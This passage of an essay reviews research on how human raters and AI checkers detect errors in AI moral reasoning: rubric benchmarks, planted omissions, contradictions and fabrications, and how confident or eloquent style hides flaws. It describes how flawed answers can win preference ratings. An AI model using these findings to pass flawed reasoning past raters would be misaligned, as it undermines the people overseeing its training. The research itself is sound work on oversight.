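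A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, so researchers can use it to grade reasoning without deciding which verdict is right. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 people with degrees or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for critically important to −3 for critically detrimental. An AI judge marks which criteria an answer meets. An answer that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones scores 100, and the reverse scores 0.

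People can apply such criteria fairly consistently. When two experts independently checked answers against the rubrics, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The research team also had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the scenarios. The two groups of arguments had average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, so the rubrics showed no clear bias toward either side, although a sample of 30 could hide a modest one. The experts were a narrow group, as about 74 per cent were men and 83 per cent came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

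A total score can hide a serious omission. A MoReBench rubric has 23 criteria on average, each typically worth a little over 2 points, positive or negative, so an answer that misses one critically important criterion loses only about 6 per cent of the available points. The care-home answer could ignore the father's wishes and still get a high mark. Single criteria are therefore more useful than totals for testing reviewers. Researchers can establish that an answer fails a critical criterion, then check which reviewers notice the failure.

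That works only if the criteria are good. Under Chiu and colleagues' instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used one AI model to check 11,450 of the criteria against this rule and propose rewrites, and another to review the rewrites. They changed 44 per cent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Many of the original criteria had combined several requirements or required a point to be made in a particular way.

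Zhu and Lazar read the rise as evidence that the benchmark had underrated the models. They may be right, but broader criteria are also easier to meet, so some of the rise would have occurred even if the original criteria were fair. The rewriting also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 11.7 points to 7.6. Broadening a criterion can remove a useful distinction. For example, the care-home answer fails "considers what the father wants" but passes the broader "considers the father's interests", so a small change of wording determines whether a reviewer who objects has detected an error or raised a false alarm.

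Expert rubrics also leave things out. Zhu and Lazar had 11 models write their own rubrics and compared them with the experts' in 100 cases, chosen because the experts seemed to have the most to add. The models' rubrics had 5,748 entries that the experts' lacked, and the experts' had 2,542 that the models' lacked. Many of the models' extra entries concerned balanced framing or practical steps, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not be moral considerations. Others concerned deception, dignity or shame, so a reviewer who objects to something outside the rubric may be right.

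Tennant and colleagues raise a separate problem with grading one answer at a time. A model might argue well for whichever verdict the user seems to want, and its arguments for opposite verdicts would both score highly on a rubric that is fair to both sides.

### The reviewer's own later judgment

Researchers can also score a reviewer's judgment against her own later one. She judges an AI output once under ordinary conditions, and again when she is rested and has more facts and more time. This measures how much she overlooked by her own standards, so two reviewers with opposed moral views can both score well.

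This scoring method should suit relativists and constructivists better than realists, because it misses any blind spot that survives reflection. It could also err in the other direction, because a suggestible reviewer might accept anything a researcher points out. Researchers could check for this by also pointing out irrelevant details, such as the length of the daughter's message, and counting how often the reviewer agrees that the answer should have mentioned them.

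### Modeling disagreement instead of outvoting it

When reviewers disagree, researchers can treat the right label as unknown and estimate it together with each person's reliability. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) did this with more than 250,000 labels from nearly 700 annotators. The annotators had marked whether each of over 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news passages expressed moral values such as care, fairness or loyalty. The paper used a variant of the Dawid-Skene model, which infers each annotator's error rates from the pattern of agreement across all the texts.

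Applied to moral errors, the method would start with the odds that an answer is flawed and multiply them once for each reviewer. The multiplier is the chance of her response if the answer is flawed, divided by its chance if the answer is sound. Suppose that half of all answers are flawed and that Ruth, who flags 80 per cent of flawed answers and 10 per cent of sound ones, objects to this one. Two weaker reviewers, who flag 30 per cent of flawed answers and 20 per cent of sound ones, let it pass. The odds are

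(0.8 / 0.1) × (0.7 / 0.8) × (0.7 / 0.8) ≈ 6.1,

or about an 86 per cent chance that the answer is flawed. A vote would have called it sound by two to one.

Skorski and Landowska used this method to estimate that human annotators missed 52.7 per cent of the moral content on average, with a false-positive rate of 10.1 per cent. Three AI models missed 19.4 per cent on average, with a false-positive rate of 16.1 per cent. Those averages correspond to a d′ of roughly 1.2 for the people and 1.9 for the models. An independent expert reviewed a selection of posts in which the AI had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and agreed with the AI in most cases. These figures can't be used to estimate how well people or models detect moral errors, because noticing that a tweet appeals to loyalty is a different task from noticing that an argument neglects someone.

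The standard Dawid-Skene calculation also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, given the true label. If nine out of ten reviewers always overlook absent relatives, it will classify the tenth reviewer's objections as false alarms.

### When one reviewer is right and the majority is wrong

The reviewers who would be most useful for correcting a model can get lower scores under any answer key based on consensus. Suppose a majority judges 100 of 200 answers flawed and the other 100 sound, but 20 of those 100 "sound" answers neglect an absent relative, a real error that most people miss. Nadia flags all 20 and Paul flags none. Each also flags 80 of the 100 answers the majority judged flawed and 8 of the 80 that really are sound.

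| Reviewer | d′ by the majority's key | d′ by a corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 1.42 | 2.25 |
| Paul | 2.25 | 1.71 |

Paul counts as the better reviewer if the majority's moral judgments are the answer key. A developer who chose raters by that key would be selecting people for the blind spot they share with the majority. A larger panel would not help if the whole society had the same blind spot.

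Some relativists might reply that Nadia has nothing to be right about if her group gives absent relatives no weight. That could be true of some groups. More often, a group does care about absent relatives, but its members failed to apply their own standard when reading a well-written paragraph.

Scoring by consensus is most defensible when a good reason can overturn the majority's verdict. Nadia can explain what the 20 answers are missing. Researchers can then show her explanation to the reviewers who passed those answers, without revealing how many people agree with her, and ask whether it identifies a fault. If the reviewers agree that it does, the researchers correct the answer key and rescore everyone. Most of Tom's objections to sound answers would fail this test. Some of Nadia's objections might not need her colleagues' agreement, because anyone can check directly whether an answer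 relies on a false premise or contradicts itself.

This defense no longer works if Nadia's colleagues hear her reason, think it over and still reject it. Researchers could report such disputed answers separately instead of scoring them as right or wrong, so that Nadia at least doesn't lose points for them. The scores would then cover only errors that people recognize once someone points them out. The care-home omission is probably one of those, but people may not recognize the worst moral errors an AI could make even after being told about them.

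## Experiments with errors planted in moral reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in moral reasoning and asked 800 people whether they saw any. About six in ten of those who read an explanation with a missing step reported no error.

### How the researchers planted the errors

Park and colleagues took 400 scenarios from a benchmark called MORALISE. Each scenario has an image and a short text about a social situation, and human annotators had labeled half of them morally acceptable and half unacceptable. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote step-by-step explanations ending in a verdict. Each scenario had one explanation that reached the benchmark's verdict and one that reached the opposite, making 800 items. Another AI model and two annotators checked that the original explanations had no missing critical steps, contradictions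 or made-up details.

The researchers then planted errors in some of the explanations, each time choosing a sentence that mattered to the verdict. They created omissions by deleting the sentence and editing the surrounding text to hide the gap. They created contradictions by rewriting the sentence to conflict with an earlier step, and fabrications by adding a plausible detail that appeared in neither the image nor the text.

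Suppose a sound version of the care-home answer includes the sentence "He has told you that he wants to stay." Deleting that sentence is an omission. Saying later that he has never expressed a preference is a contradiction, and inventing a doctor who recommends the move is a fabrication.

Participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each saw only one item, so they could not learn from earlier items what kind of error to look for. They first answered the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" They then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, their agreement with the verdict and their willingness to trust the system to make similar judgments.

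### What people noticed

| Explanation | Flagged when the verdict was right | Flagged when the verdict was wrong | Flagged overall | d′ overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 15.5% | |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Fabricated detail | 51% | 78% | 66.3% | 1.44 |

Park and colleagues do not report d′, which measures how well people tell flawed answers from sound ones, so the last column is calculated from their overall percentages. Because each participant judged only one item, it describes the participants as a group.

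If 15.5 per cent of participants would have flagged whatever they read, the share who really noticed the omission was about (39.4 − 15.5) / (100 − 15.5), or 28 per cent. The same correction gives 63 per cent for contradictions and 60 per cent for fabrications. In the earlier model of preference training, at least 29 per cent of raters had to notice a flaw for the sound answer to beat a flawed but somewhat better written one, and 44 per cent if the flawed answer was much better written. On these figures, training would discourage contradictions and fabrications but might well reward omissions. The comparison is rough, partly because raters usually see two answers side by side, and the second may mention what the first leaves out.

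Participants who missed an error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 on average, close to the 3.23 for explanations without errors and well above the 1.99 among those who flagged an error. Agreement with the verdict followed the same pattern. Participants were also most likely to miss an error and then agree with the verdict or trust the system (a rating of 5 or more) when the error was an omission. Park and colleagues report inconsistent figures for how often this happened, with 27.5 per cent of omission trials in the main results and 35 to 42 per cent in an appendix, but the figures for contradictions and fabrications are between 9 and 15 per cent in both.

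People who agreed more with the verdict flagged fewer errors, with a correlation of −0.29. Agreement may make people careless, but people may also have rejected the verdict because they found an error, or looked for reasons to object because they disliked the verdict.

The wording of the first question also limits what we can learn about values from the experiment. A participant might think an explanation callous, or see that it ignores someone's interests, and still answer truthfully that it contains no factual or logical error. On the other hand, the question prompted participants to look for errors, which the daughter who asks about her father would have to do unprompted.

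### When the verdict is wrong

Park and colleagues randomly assigned people to right or wrong verdicts, so the effect of the verdict is easier to interpret than the correlation. For every kind of explanation, including those with no planted error, a wrong verdict led more people to report an error. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants took their disagreement with the verdict as evidence that the reasoning was faulty.

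A few of the 27 per cent of participants who flagged these explanations may have spotted a real moral error that the researchers' categories did not include. An explanation that reaches the wrong moral verdict without omitting, contradicting or inventing anything must have some other flaw, perhaps giving a minor consideration too much weight, unless the benchmark's label is mistaken.

About 28 per cent of readers noticed an omission when the verdict was right, and about 29 per cent when it was wrong. For contradictions the share rose from 53 to 75 per cent, and for fabrications from 49 to 70 per cent. Perhaps people read the sentences on the page more critically when they dislike the verdict, but this does little to help them think of a sentence that is missing. The evidence for this is thin, since each percentage in the table's first two columns is based on roughly 100 people. By d′, which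 corrects for people who flag anything, readers even did worse on omissions when the verdict was wrong (0.56, against 1.25 when it was right), although the higher figure depends on a false-alarm rate of only about four people in 100.

The daughter in the care-home example is probably most like the participants who read a correct verdict, because they mostly agreed with what they read. Only 31 per cent of them flagged an omission.

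### Confident wording

The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged versions and "definitely" or "it is evident that" in confident ones. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error. They reported one in 50.4 per cent of hedged explanations, 47.0 per cent of neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of confident ones. Average agreement and average trust in the system hardly changed.

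It is less clear that confident wording made people worse at telling flawed explanations from clean ones. Park and colleagues describe the three percentages as averages over the error types, but their mean of 46 per cent is much closer to the rate for all explanations, including clean ones (about 48 per cent), than to the rate for flawed ones (58 per cent). If the percentages include clean explanations, part of the drop could reflect fewer false alarms. Still, the effect was strongest for omissions, so confident wording probably did hide some real errors.

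### Why omissions escape

To notice an omission, a reader has to compare the text with her own idea of what a complete argument would contain. With a contradiction or a detail that isn't in the picture, she can point to the error in the text itself.

Readers also fill in missing steps, often without realizing it. If an explanation says that a man is wrong to shove a stranger, few people will complain that it never says shoving can hurt. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the steps they left out may have seemed too obvious to mention. A participant who did not object to a missing step like that made no real mistake, so the experiment may understate how well people notice the omissions that matter. We can't tell by how much, because the researchers did not separate trivial omissions from serious ones.

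People are poor at noticing that they are missing information. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) had 1,261 people read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school. One group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral fact. The other groups read the neutral fact and the arguments for only one side. Those who read one side considered their information just as adequate as those who read both sides did, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident in their recommendation (71 versus 65 on a 100-point scale).

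The missing arguments strongly affected what readers recommended. About 55 per cent of the full-information group recommended merging, compared with roughly 88 per cent of those who read only the case for it and 23 per cent of those who read only the case against. When some of the one-sided readers then saw the other side, most kept their original recommendation, but enough changed their minds that their overall support for merging came close to that of the full-information group. So the missing arguments did matter to readers, who had not realized that anything was missing.

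Consumer researchers call the same tendency omission neglect. Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, describe two forms of it. People either treat partial information as complete or assume that whatever is missing matches what they have been told. A shopper who reads that a pen writes smoothly may assume that the ink doesn't smear either. Likewise, a reader who finds an answer tactful towards a daughter may assume that it is just as careful about her father. Applying this research to moral advice is a guess, since the experiments all involved products.

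Omissions are not always harder for people to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed clinical notes with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as objective errors, probably because doctors know what a clinical note should contain. Someone rating advice about an aging parent may not know what that advice should include.

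### How often real answers leave something out

Omissions matter more because they appear to be common in AI outputs. Park and colleagues asked six models to explain their verdicts on 200 scenarios, and had GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, label the errors. They report that omissions were the most common kind, appearing in roughly 56 to 68 per cent of the explanations.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which reports that only 23 per cent of GPT-5.2's own explanations contained any error. The larger figure may be a share of the errors rather than of the explanations. Even 23 per cent may be too high, because an AI checker given the same labeling instructions flagged 20 per cent of explanations that people had confirmed had no errors. However, two annotators who reviewed a sample of the labels agreed with 92 per cent of them. Omissions are probably the most frequent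 of the three errors in these models, but the experiment does not give a reliable rate.

Models can often list moral considerations that they leave out of their answers. Zhu and Lazar compared three leading models' ordinary answers to moral dilemmas with criteria that experts had written for the same cases. The answers satisfied 68 to 72 per cent of the criteria, by weight. When the same models listed what a good answer should consider, the lists covered 84 to 89 per cent. A list has room for more considerations than an answer, and a good answer needn't mention everything. But the gap suggests that if somebody notices the omissions, a developer could correct many of them without teaching the model anything new about morality.

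### Whether AI checkers do better

Park and colleagues also gave six AI models the participants' first question. The models caught 30 to 68 per cent of omissions, compared with 70 to 94 per cent of contradictions and 50 to 88 per cent of fabrications. Repeating the check helped little. When the researchers checked 50 omissions five times each, 58 per cent went undetected every time.

Much depended on the instructions. The d′ figures below are again calculated from the paper's percentages.

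| Instructions to the AI checker | Clean explanations flagged | Omissions caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 0.35 |
| Look for three error types, with definitions | 20% | 79% | 1.65 |
| Check in particular for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 1.28 |

Defining the error types made the checker much better at recognizing omissions. Pressing it to look for missing premises mainly made it object more often. It caught a few more omissions, but it flagged half of the clean explanations and missed more contradictions and fabrications. Park and colleagues point out that someone has to suspect a type of error before telling a checker to look for it.

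Fox and colleagues found a similar weakness in AI systems that check clinical notes against transcripts of the consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes, with a single error planted in one note of each pair, and tested eight AI judge designs. The judges scored the flawed note below the version without the error in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission, where chance would give 50. Rewording the instructions and taking a vote among several judgments did not make the judges usable.

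It helped to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note contained each one. The best version of this method caught 37 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the sound ones. Checking for a named fact is much easier than answering an open question about what is missing.

A checker of moral advice has no transcript that contains everything the advice should mention. The daughter didn't mention what her father wants, so a checker that listed the facts in her message would miss it too. The checker would have to list what matters in such a decision, and Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that current models can produce good lists of this kind. Nobody in these experiments tried using such a list to check moral advice.

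AI systems also leave things out when they write answer keys for grading other systems. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in such keys and found that AI reviewers caught wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check an entry that is there, but has to redo the author's work to find one that is missing. If reviewers mostly remove wrong entries, omissions will make up a growing share of the errors left in the key.

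### Other kinds of moral error

Park and colleagues' three categories describe faults in an argument. Moral reasoning can also fail in ways that they don't separate or don't cover.

| Error | Care-home example | What a reviewer must bring | Evidence that people notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing party | The answer never asks what the father wants | The habit of asking who else the decision affects | Indirect: Park and colleagues deleted premises, but did not test missing people separately |
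| Wrong weight | It puts a slightly easier routine above a lucid father's refusal | A view of how much each consideration should count | No direct test |
| Misapplied principle | It lets the family decide "because he lacks capacity", though he understands the choice | Knowledge of when the principle applies | No direct test |
| False factual premise | It claims that no family can arrange care at night | Knowledge of the facts, or the time to check them | Partial: Park and colleagues' participants could check invented details against the image and text |
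| Reasons that do not match the choice | It praises his right to decide, then advises moving him against his will | A check of the verdict against the reasons | Partial: Park and colleagues planted contradictions between steps |

Models do make several of these errors. In *MoReBench*, the set of expert rubrics for moral dilemmas, one model considered the use of AI in mental health care without mentioning the patients. Across 14 models, reasoning met only about 48 per cent of the criteria for weighing considerations against one another. When told which moral theory to use, the models scored about 66 per cent on Kantian ethics and 57 per cent on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which grounds morality in agreements that self-interested people would accept. Zhu and Lazar's criticisms of the rubrics suggest that the models did better than these scores indicate, but probably do not suggest that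 these faults are rare.

Planting a wrong weight takes more than deleting a sentence, because the experimenter has to know roughly what the right weight is, and reasonable people may disagree about that. She could start with a gross error, such as an answer that counts the cost of parking as heavily as the father's safety, and make the imbalance smaller until readers stop noticing it. Misapplied principles are easier to plant, because she can state the principle's conditions in the scenario and then change a fact so that they no longer hold. The scenario then gives readers everything they need to catch the error.

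Some false premises are harder to check than others. Park and colleagues' participants only had to look back at the picture, but a reader would have to know local prices or look them up to spot a false claim about the cost of night care. Detection rates for fabricated visual details are therefore a poor guide to how often people would catch false claims about the wider world.

### Reasons that do not match the choice

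An answer can appeal to admirable principles but recommend something they don't support. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for this mismatch in 13 language models. They collected more than 600 responses to six well-known dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. AI judges placed each response on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason about punishment and self-interest, those in the middle about social expectations and rules, and those at the top about abstract principles.

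The judges put 86 per cent of the responses at the top two stages, where only about a fifth of people typically score. Some of the models combined justifications at these stages with choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of stages 3 and 4. The gap between justifications and choices was largest in medium-sized models and smallest in large ones trained for reasoning. Across all the models, the two were still fairly closely related, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match).

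This is weak evidence of incoherence. Kohlberg's scale grades the reasons people give, and someone at any stage can defend either choice. A man might refuse to steal the drug because he fears prison or because he respects property on principle. A rule-following choice after a high-minded argument could therefore be consistent. Kasat and colleagues accept that the theory is contested and that AI judges may be responding to the elevated language that the models learned in training. The finding that models use high-principled language whatever the dilemma is more secure than the finding that their choices contradict those principles.

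The nearest evidence on whether human readers notice a mismatch, which Kasat and colleagues did not test, comes from experiments on whether people notice a switch in their own opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements, then used a hidden paper slip to reverse the meaning of two of them. When people read their answers aloud and explained them, they immediately noticed only 41 per cent of the reversals. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. Even when people had chosen the most extreme rating, they missed nearly a third of the reversals.

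People may be more critical of a stranger's argument than of their own, so these rates don't apply directly to AI answers. But they show that people can produce good reasons for a moral position without noticing that it isn't theirs. A reader who does this could easily fill a similar gap in a chatbot's answer, by supplying a connection between its principles and its advice that the answer lacks.

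In a similar experiment, reported in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people do the work of AI raters by choosing the better of two AI answers and then explaining their choice. On some trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants failed to report 91 per cent of these swaps. One had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet. The questions were general rather than moral, and some people said afterwards that they had sensed something odd. Even so, a rater's written reasons are weak evidence that she compared the answers carefully, and a developer could not rely on them to learn which moral errors she had noticed.

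## Ratings of fluent and confident moral prose

Researchers can measure how often people notice particular faults by planting errors. In most studies of how people judge AI moral prose, they instead ask readers which of two passages is better, much as developers ask raters in preference training. In several of these studies, readers preferred a model's moral reasoning to a person's, even a professional ethicist's. Researchers have had trouble telling whether readers found the model's passages better reasoned or only better written.

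### GPT-4 against students and a columnist

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course why ten actions were or were not wrong, and picked the best answer to each question. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions and kept its first answers. A representative sample of 286 American adults compared the answers in pairs, in ten respects, without knowing that a machine had written any of them.

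Readers compared ten pairs of answers, each with one from GPT-4 and one from a student. On average, they judged GPT-4's answer more intelligent in about three more pairs than the student's. The gap was about two pairs for agreement, one and a half for trustworthiness and just over one for virtue. Readers found neither source more compassionate.

In one scenario, a man who wants money for drugs holds a passerby at gunpoint. In the student's answer, this was wrong because the man had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction. In GPT-4's answer, it was wrong because he had threatened the victim's life, violated his right to safety and autonomy, and prolonged a cycle of addiction. Both answers assume an addiction, and the student's also assumes that the victim works hard, but neither fact is in the scenario. Aharoni and colleagues asked which answer was better, not whether either contained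 a mistake, so their results can't show how many readers noticed these assumptions.

Danica Dillion of the University of North Carolina and her colleagues compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with a stronger human adviser, Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, but no more nuanced. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which could explain part of the difference.

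In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that crowd workers who read quickly may reject an answer that Appiah thought about for a long time. His objection is a good reason not to conclude that GPT-4o's advice was better. But developers often train models on quick judgments by paid raters, so the ratings are still a reasonable guide to what preference training would reward.

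Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's on more even terms. They used 20 of his dilemmas that the Times had published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have seen his answers. (They note that GPT-4o's training data may have overlapped with the columns in Dillion's study.) They also gave GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate, to reduce differences in style. In a pilot study, readers rated the two sources about equally useful but chose GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time when they had to pick one. A panel of ethics scholars and clergy chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, although the panel was too small to rule out an even split. In the main study, readers who did not know the source chose it 53.7 per cent of the time.

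These percentages roughly estimate e, the chance that a rater who misses a flaw chooses the better-written answer. The earlier examples used 0.7 and 0.9. If e is 0.54, a sound answer wins once about 7 per cent of raters notice the flaw in its rival. If e is 0.596, the figure for ordinary online participants in the pilot, about 16 per cent must notice. A larger share of participants noticed the omissions in Park and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers had told them to look for errors. But Appiah writes well, and GPT-4 was imitating him. A polished answer probably has a bigger advantage over a clumsy one, and raters in preference training often see such pairs.

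### How much of the preference is style

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues in the same journal, attributes the higher ratings to the style of GPT-4's answers. The original experiment is consistent with this explanation. GPT-4's answers were about 25 per cent longer than the students', even though the researchers had asked it to be brief. When readers later learned that a machine had written half of the answers, about 70 per cent said the two kinds differed in word choice, and a similar share mentioned length. Aharoni and colleagues accept that style and content are hard to separate, because readers rely on word choice to work out what a writer means.

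One of their results is harder to explain by style alone. Readers favored GPT-4 more strongly on moral wrongs, such as robbery, than on breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. If readers were only rewarding longer and smoother prose, the advantage should have been similar for both. However, a writer discussing robbery also has more chances to use impressive words such as "autonomy", so style could still explain the result.

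In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) came closer to testing style directly. They collected answers to 60 dilemmas from 30 people and from two versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. New participants read a mix of these answers and said whether they agreed with each verdict and its justification. They agreed more with the people on questions with no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer, but more with the AI on the hardest moral cases, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five.

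The researchers then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older version's answers to look human. It kept each one under 120 characters, used simple language and added occasional spelling mistakes. Readers no longer favored the AI in the hard cases, which suggests they had been responding partly to its style.

This is weak evidence. A 120-character answer has room for perhaps one reason, so the rewriting probably removed some of the argument along with the polish. Also, readers' preference for the older version was too small to distinguish from chance even before the rewriting. Readers clearly preferred the newer version, but Garcia and colleagues did not rewrite it.

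Readers may have liked the newer version mainly for its verdicts. In the hard cases, it was less likely than the human writers to approve of harming one person to save others, and readers tended to reject answers that mentioned deaths and lives saved. Garcia and colleagues averaged agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification into one score, so a reader who shared the AI's verdict but found its reasons poor would still have raised its average. They also found that neither an answer's length nor its typing errors alone predicted whether readers agreed with it.

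### Recognizing a machine and recognizing an error

Readers can often tell when a machine wrote a moral argument. Participants in Garcia and colleagues' study, who were paid for each correct guess, identified the source 64 per cent of the time with the older version of GPT-3.5 and 71 per cent with the newer one. Readers in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment first rated GPT-4's answers more highly, and then between 58 and 82 per cent of them picked out GPT-4's answer, depending on the scenario.

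Garcia and colleagues found that readers suspected AI when an answer was long, had no typing errors, avoided the first person or contained words such as "appropriate" and "additionally". These clues have little to do with whether an argument is sound. After the rewriting, which was supposed to keep the same ideas, readers identified the source less than 60 per cent of the time. So rewriting can make a flawed argument harder to identify as AI-written without correcting its flaws.

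Suppose a reviewer recognizes 71 per cent of AI answers as AI-written and flags all of those as flawed. If flawed answers look no more like machine writing than sound ones, she will flag 71 per cent of each. Her sensitivity (d′) to flaws is then 0, however good she is at recognizing AI writing.

Distrust of AI doesn't do much to help people recognize moral errors either. Garcia and colleagues' participants agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whoever had actually written them. This may be partly because people guessed "AI" when they disliked an answer. Meincke and colleagues avoided that problem by showing the same advice with and without its source. GPT-4's share of the choices fell from 53.7 to 46.8 per cent when readers knew the source, but nothing suggests that knowing it made them better at finding faults in the AI's advice.

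These experiments all used models that are now old. Garcia and colleagues warn that the detection rates they found may not hold for newer models. But they expect people to remain biased against text they believe is AI-written, because that bias depends on how people see AI rather than on any particular model.

### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Psychologists have studied one way good writing could hide bad reasoning: processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. *Illusory implications* (2025) describes evidence that people judge something more favorably when thinking about it feels easy, and that they rate statements as more true for this reason. This can happen even if they don't notice the feeling or regard it as evidence.

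Reber and Schwarz tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999). They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements placing a city in a country, some of them false. The students judged statements true more often when the text was in colors that stood out clearly against the white screen than when it was in fainter colors. According to *Processing of veracity cues* (2025), the students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, whether the statements were true or false. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

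Rhyme is closer to the style of a moral argument than the color of a sentence about a city is. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* (2017), a review of the research, describes an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh in which people judged rhyming sayings more accurate than ones that did not rhyme.

People can also learn to connect ease of processing with falsehood. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught participants this association, and found it simpler to teach when the ease came from color contrast than when it came from repetition. Training might therefore teach reviewers to distrust polished prose. But a reviewer who only reversed the association would reject sound, well-written answers and be no better at finding a missing consideration.

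### Assertive answers and overlooked mistakes

Park and colleagues found that people reported fewer errors in moral explanations with confident wording. An older experiment on factual mistakes helps explain why. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several language models to use an authoritative, cautious, complex or simple style when summarizing news articles, describing products and explaining how to do things. Crowd workers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves for comparison.

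The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. Their error counts were closer to the researchers' for cautious answers. However, they thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers in the models' usual style, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Overall impressions also affected how people marked particular errors. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers a question with an answer to a different one. The workers rightly marked the answer as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although neither depends on the question. The researchers suspect that people quickly form an opinion of an answer and then look for errors accordingly. The same habit could lead people to miss errors in a moral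 argument that makes a good first impression.

Hosking and colleagues also had separate groups rate each answer's assertiveness, complexity and quality. Quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Good answers may strike people as more assertive, so these correlations do not show that confident wording raised the quality ratings. But if raters do reward confidence, preference training will tend to make models sound surer than they should. Llama 2 13B, the only model in the comparison known to have had extensive preference training, was more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. This result is suggestive, but it comes from only one model, which may have differed from the others in many ways.

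Long words and technical terms make a text harder to read, so ease of reading alone doesn't easily explain why people rated complex answers more highly. They may have taken difficult language as a sign that the writer was an expert.

### One flawed argument in two styles

To see what a change of style leaves alone, suppose the daughter in the care-home example asks whether she must consult her father before moving him. One chatbot answers plainly:

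> Your father gets confused at night. A confused man cannot decide where to live. So you can decide for him without asking him.

Another answers eloquently:

> When night falls, your father loses his bearings. A mind adrift cannot choose its harbor. So the choice passes, gently and rightly, into your hands, and you need not put the question to him.

| | Plain answer | Eloquent answer |
|---|---|---|
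| Length | 28 words | 34 words |
| Imagery | None | Nightfall and a drifting boat |
| Attitude to the daughter | Neutral | Reassuring |
| Fact about the father | He is confused at night | Same |
| General claim | A confused person cannot decide where to live | Same |
| Conclusion | She may decide without asking him | Same |
| Flaw | He may be able to decide in the morning | Same |

Both answers treat a man who is confused at some hours as if he were always confused. The flaw is fairly easy to see in the plain answer, because a reader of "a confused man cannot decide" may well ask whether he is always confused. "A mind adrift" suggests a permanent condition, so a reader of the eloquent answer is less likely to think of the morning. She also reads that deciding alone would be gentle and right, which is pleasant to hear, but the answer gives her no reason to believe it.

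The plain answer is probably easier to read than the eloquent one, so research on processing fluency does not clearly predict that people would prefer the eloquent answer. If they did, its rhythm, the reassurance it gives, and the impression that its writer is wise would be more likely explanations.

Such a pair is hard to write without changing the argument. If the eloquent answer ended "and you can spare him the question", it would imply that asking would upset him, which is a new and possibly good reason not to ask. A reader who then preferred the eloquent answer might be responding to its reasoning rather than its style.

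### When eloquence is a good sign

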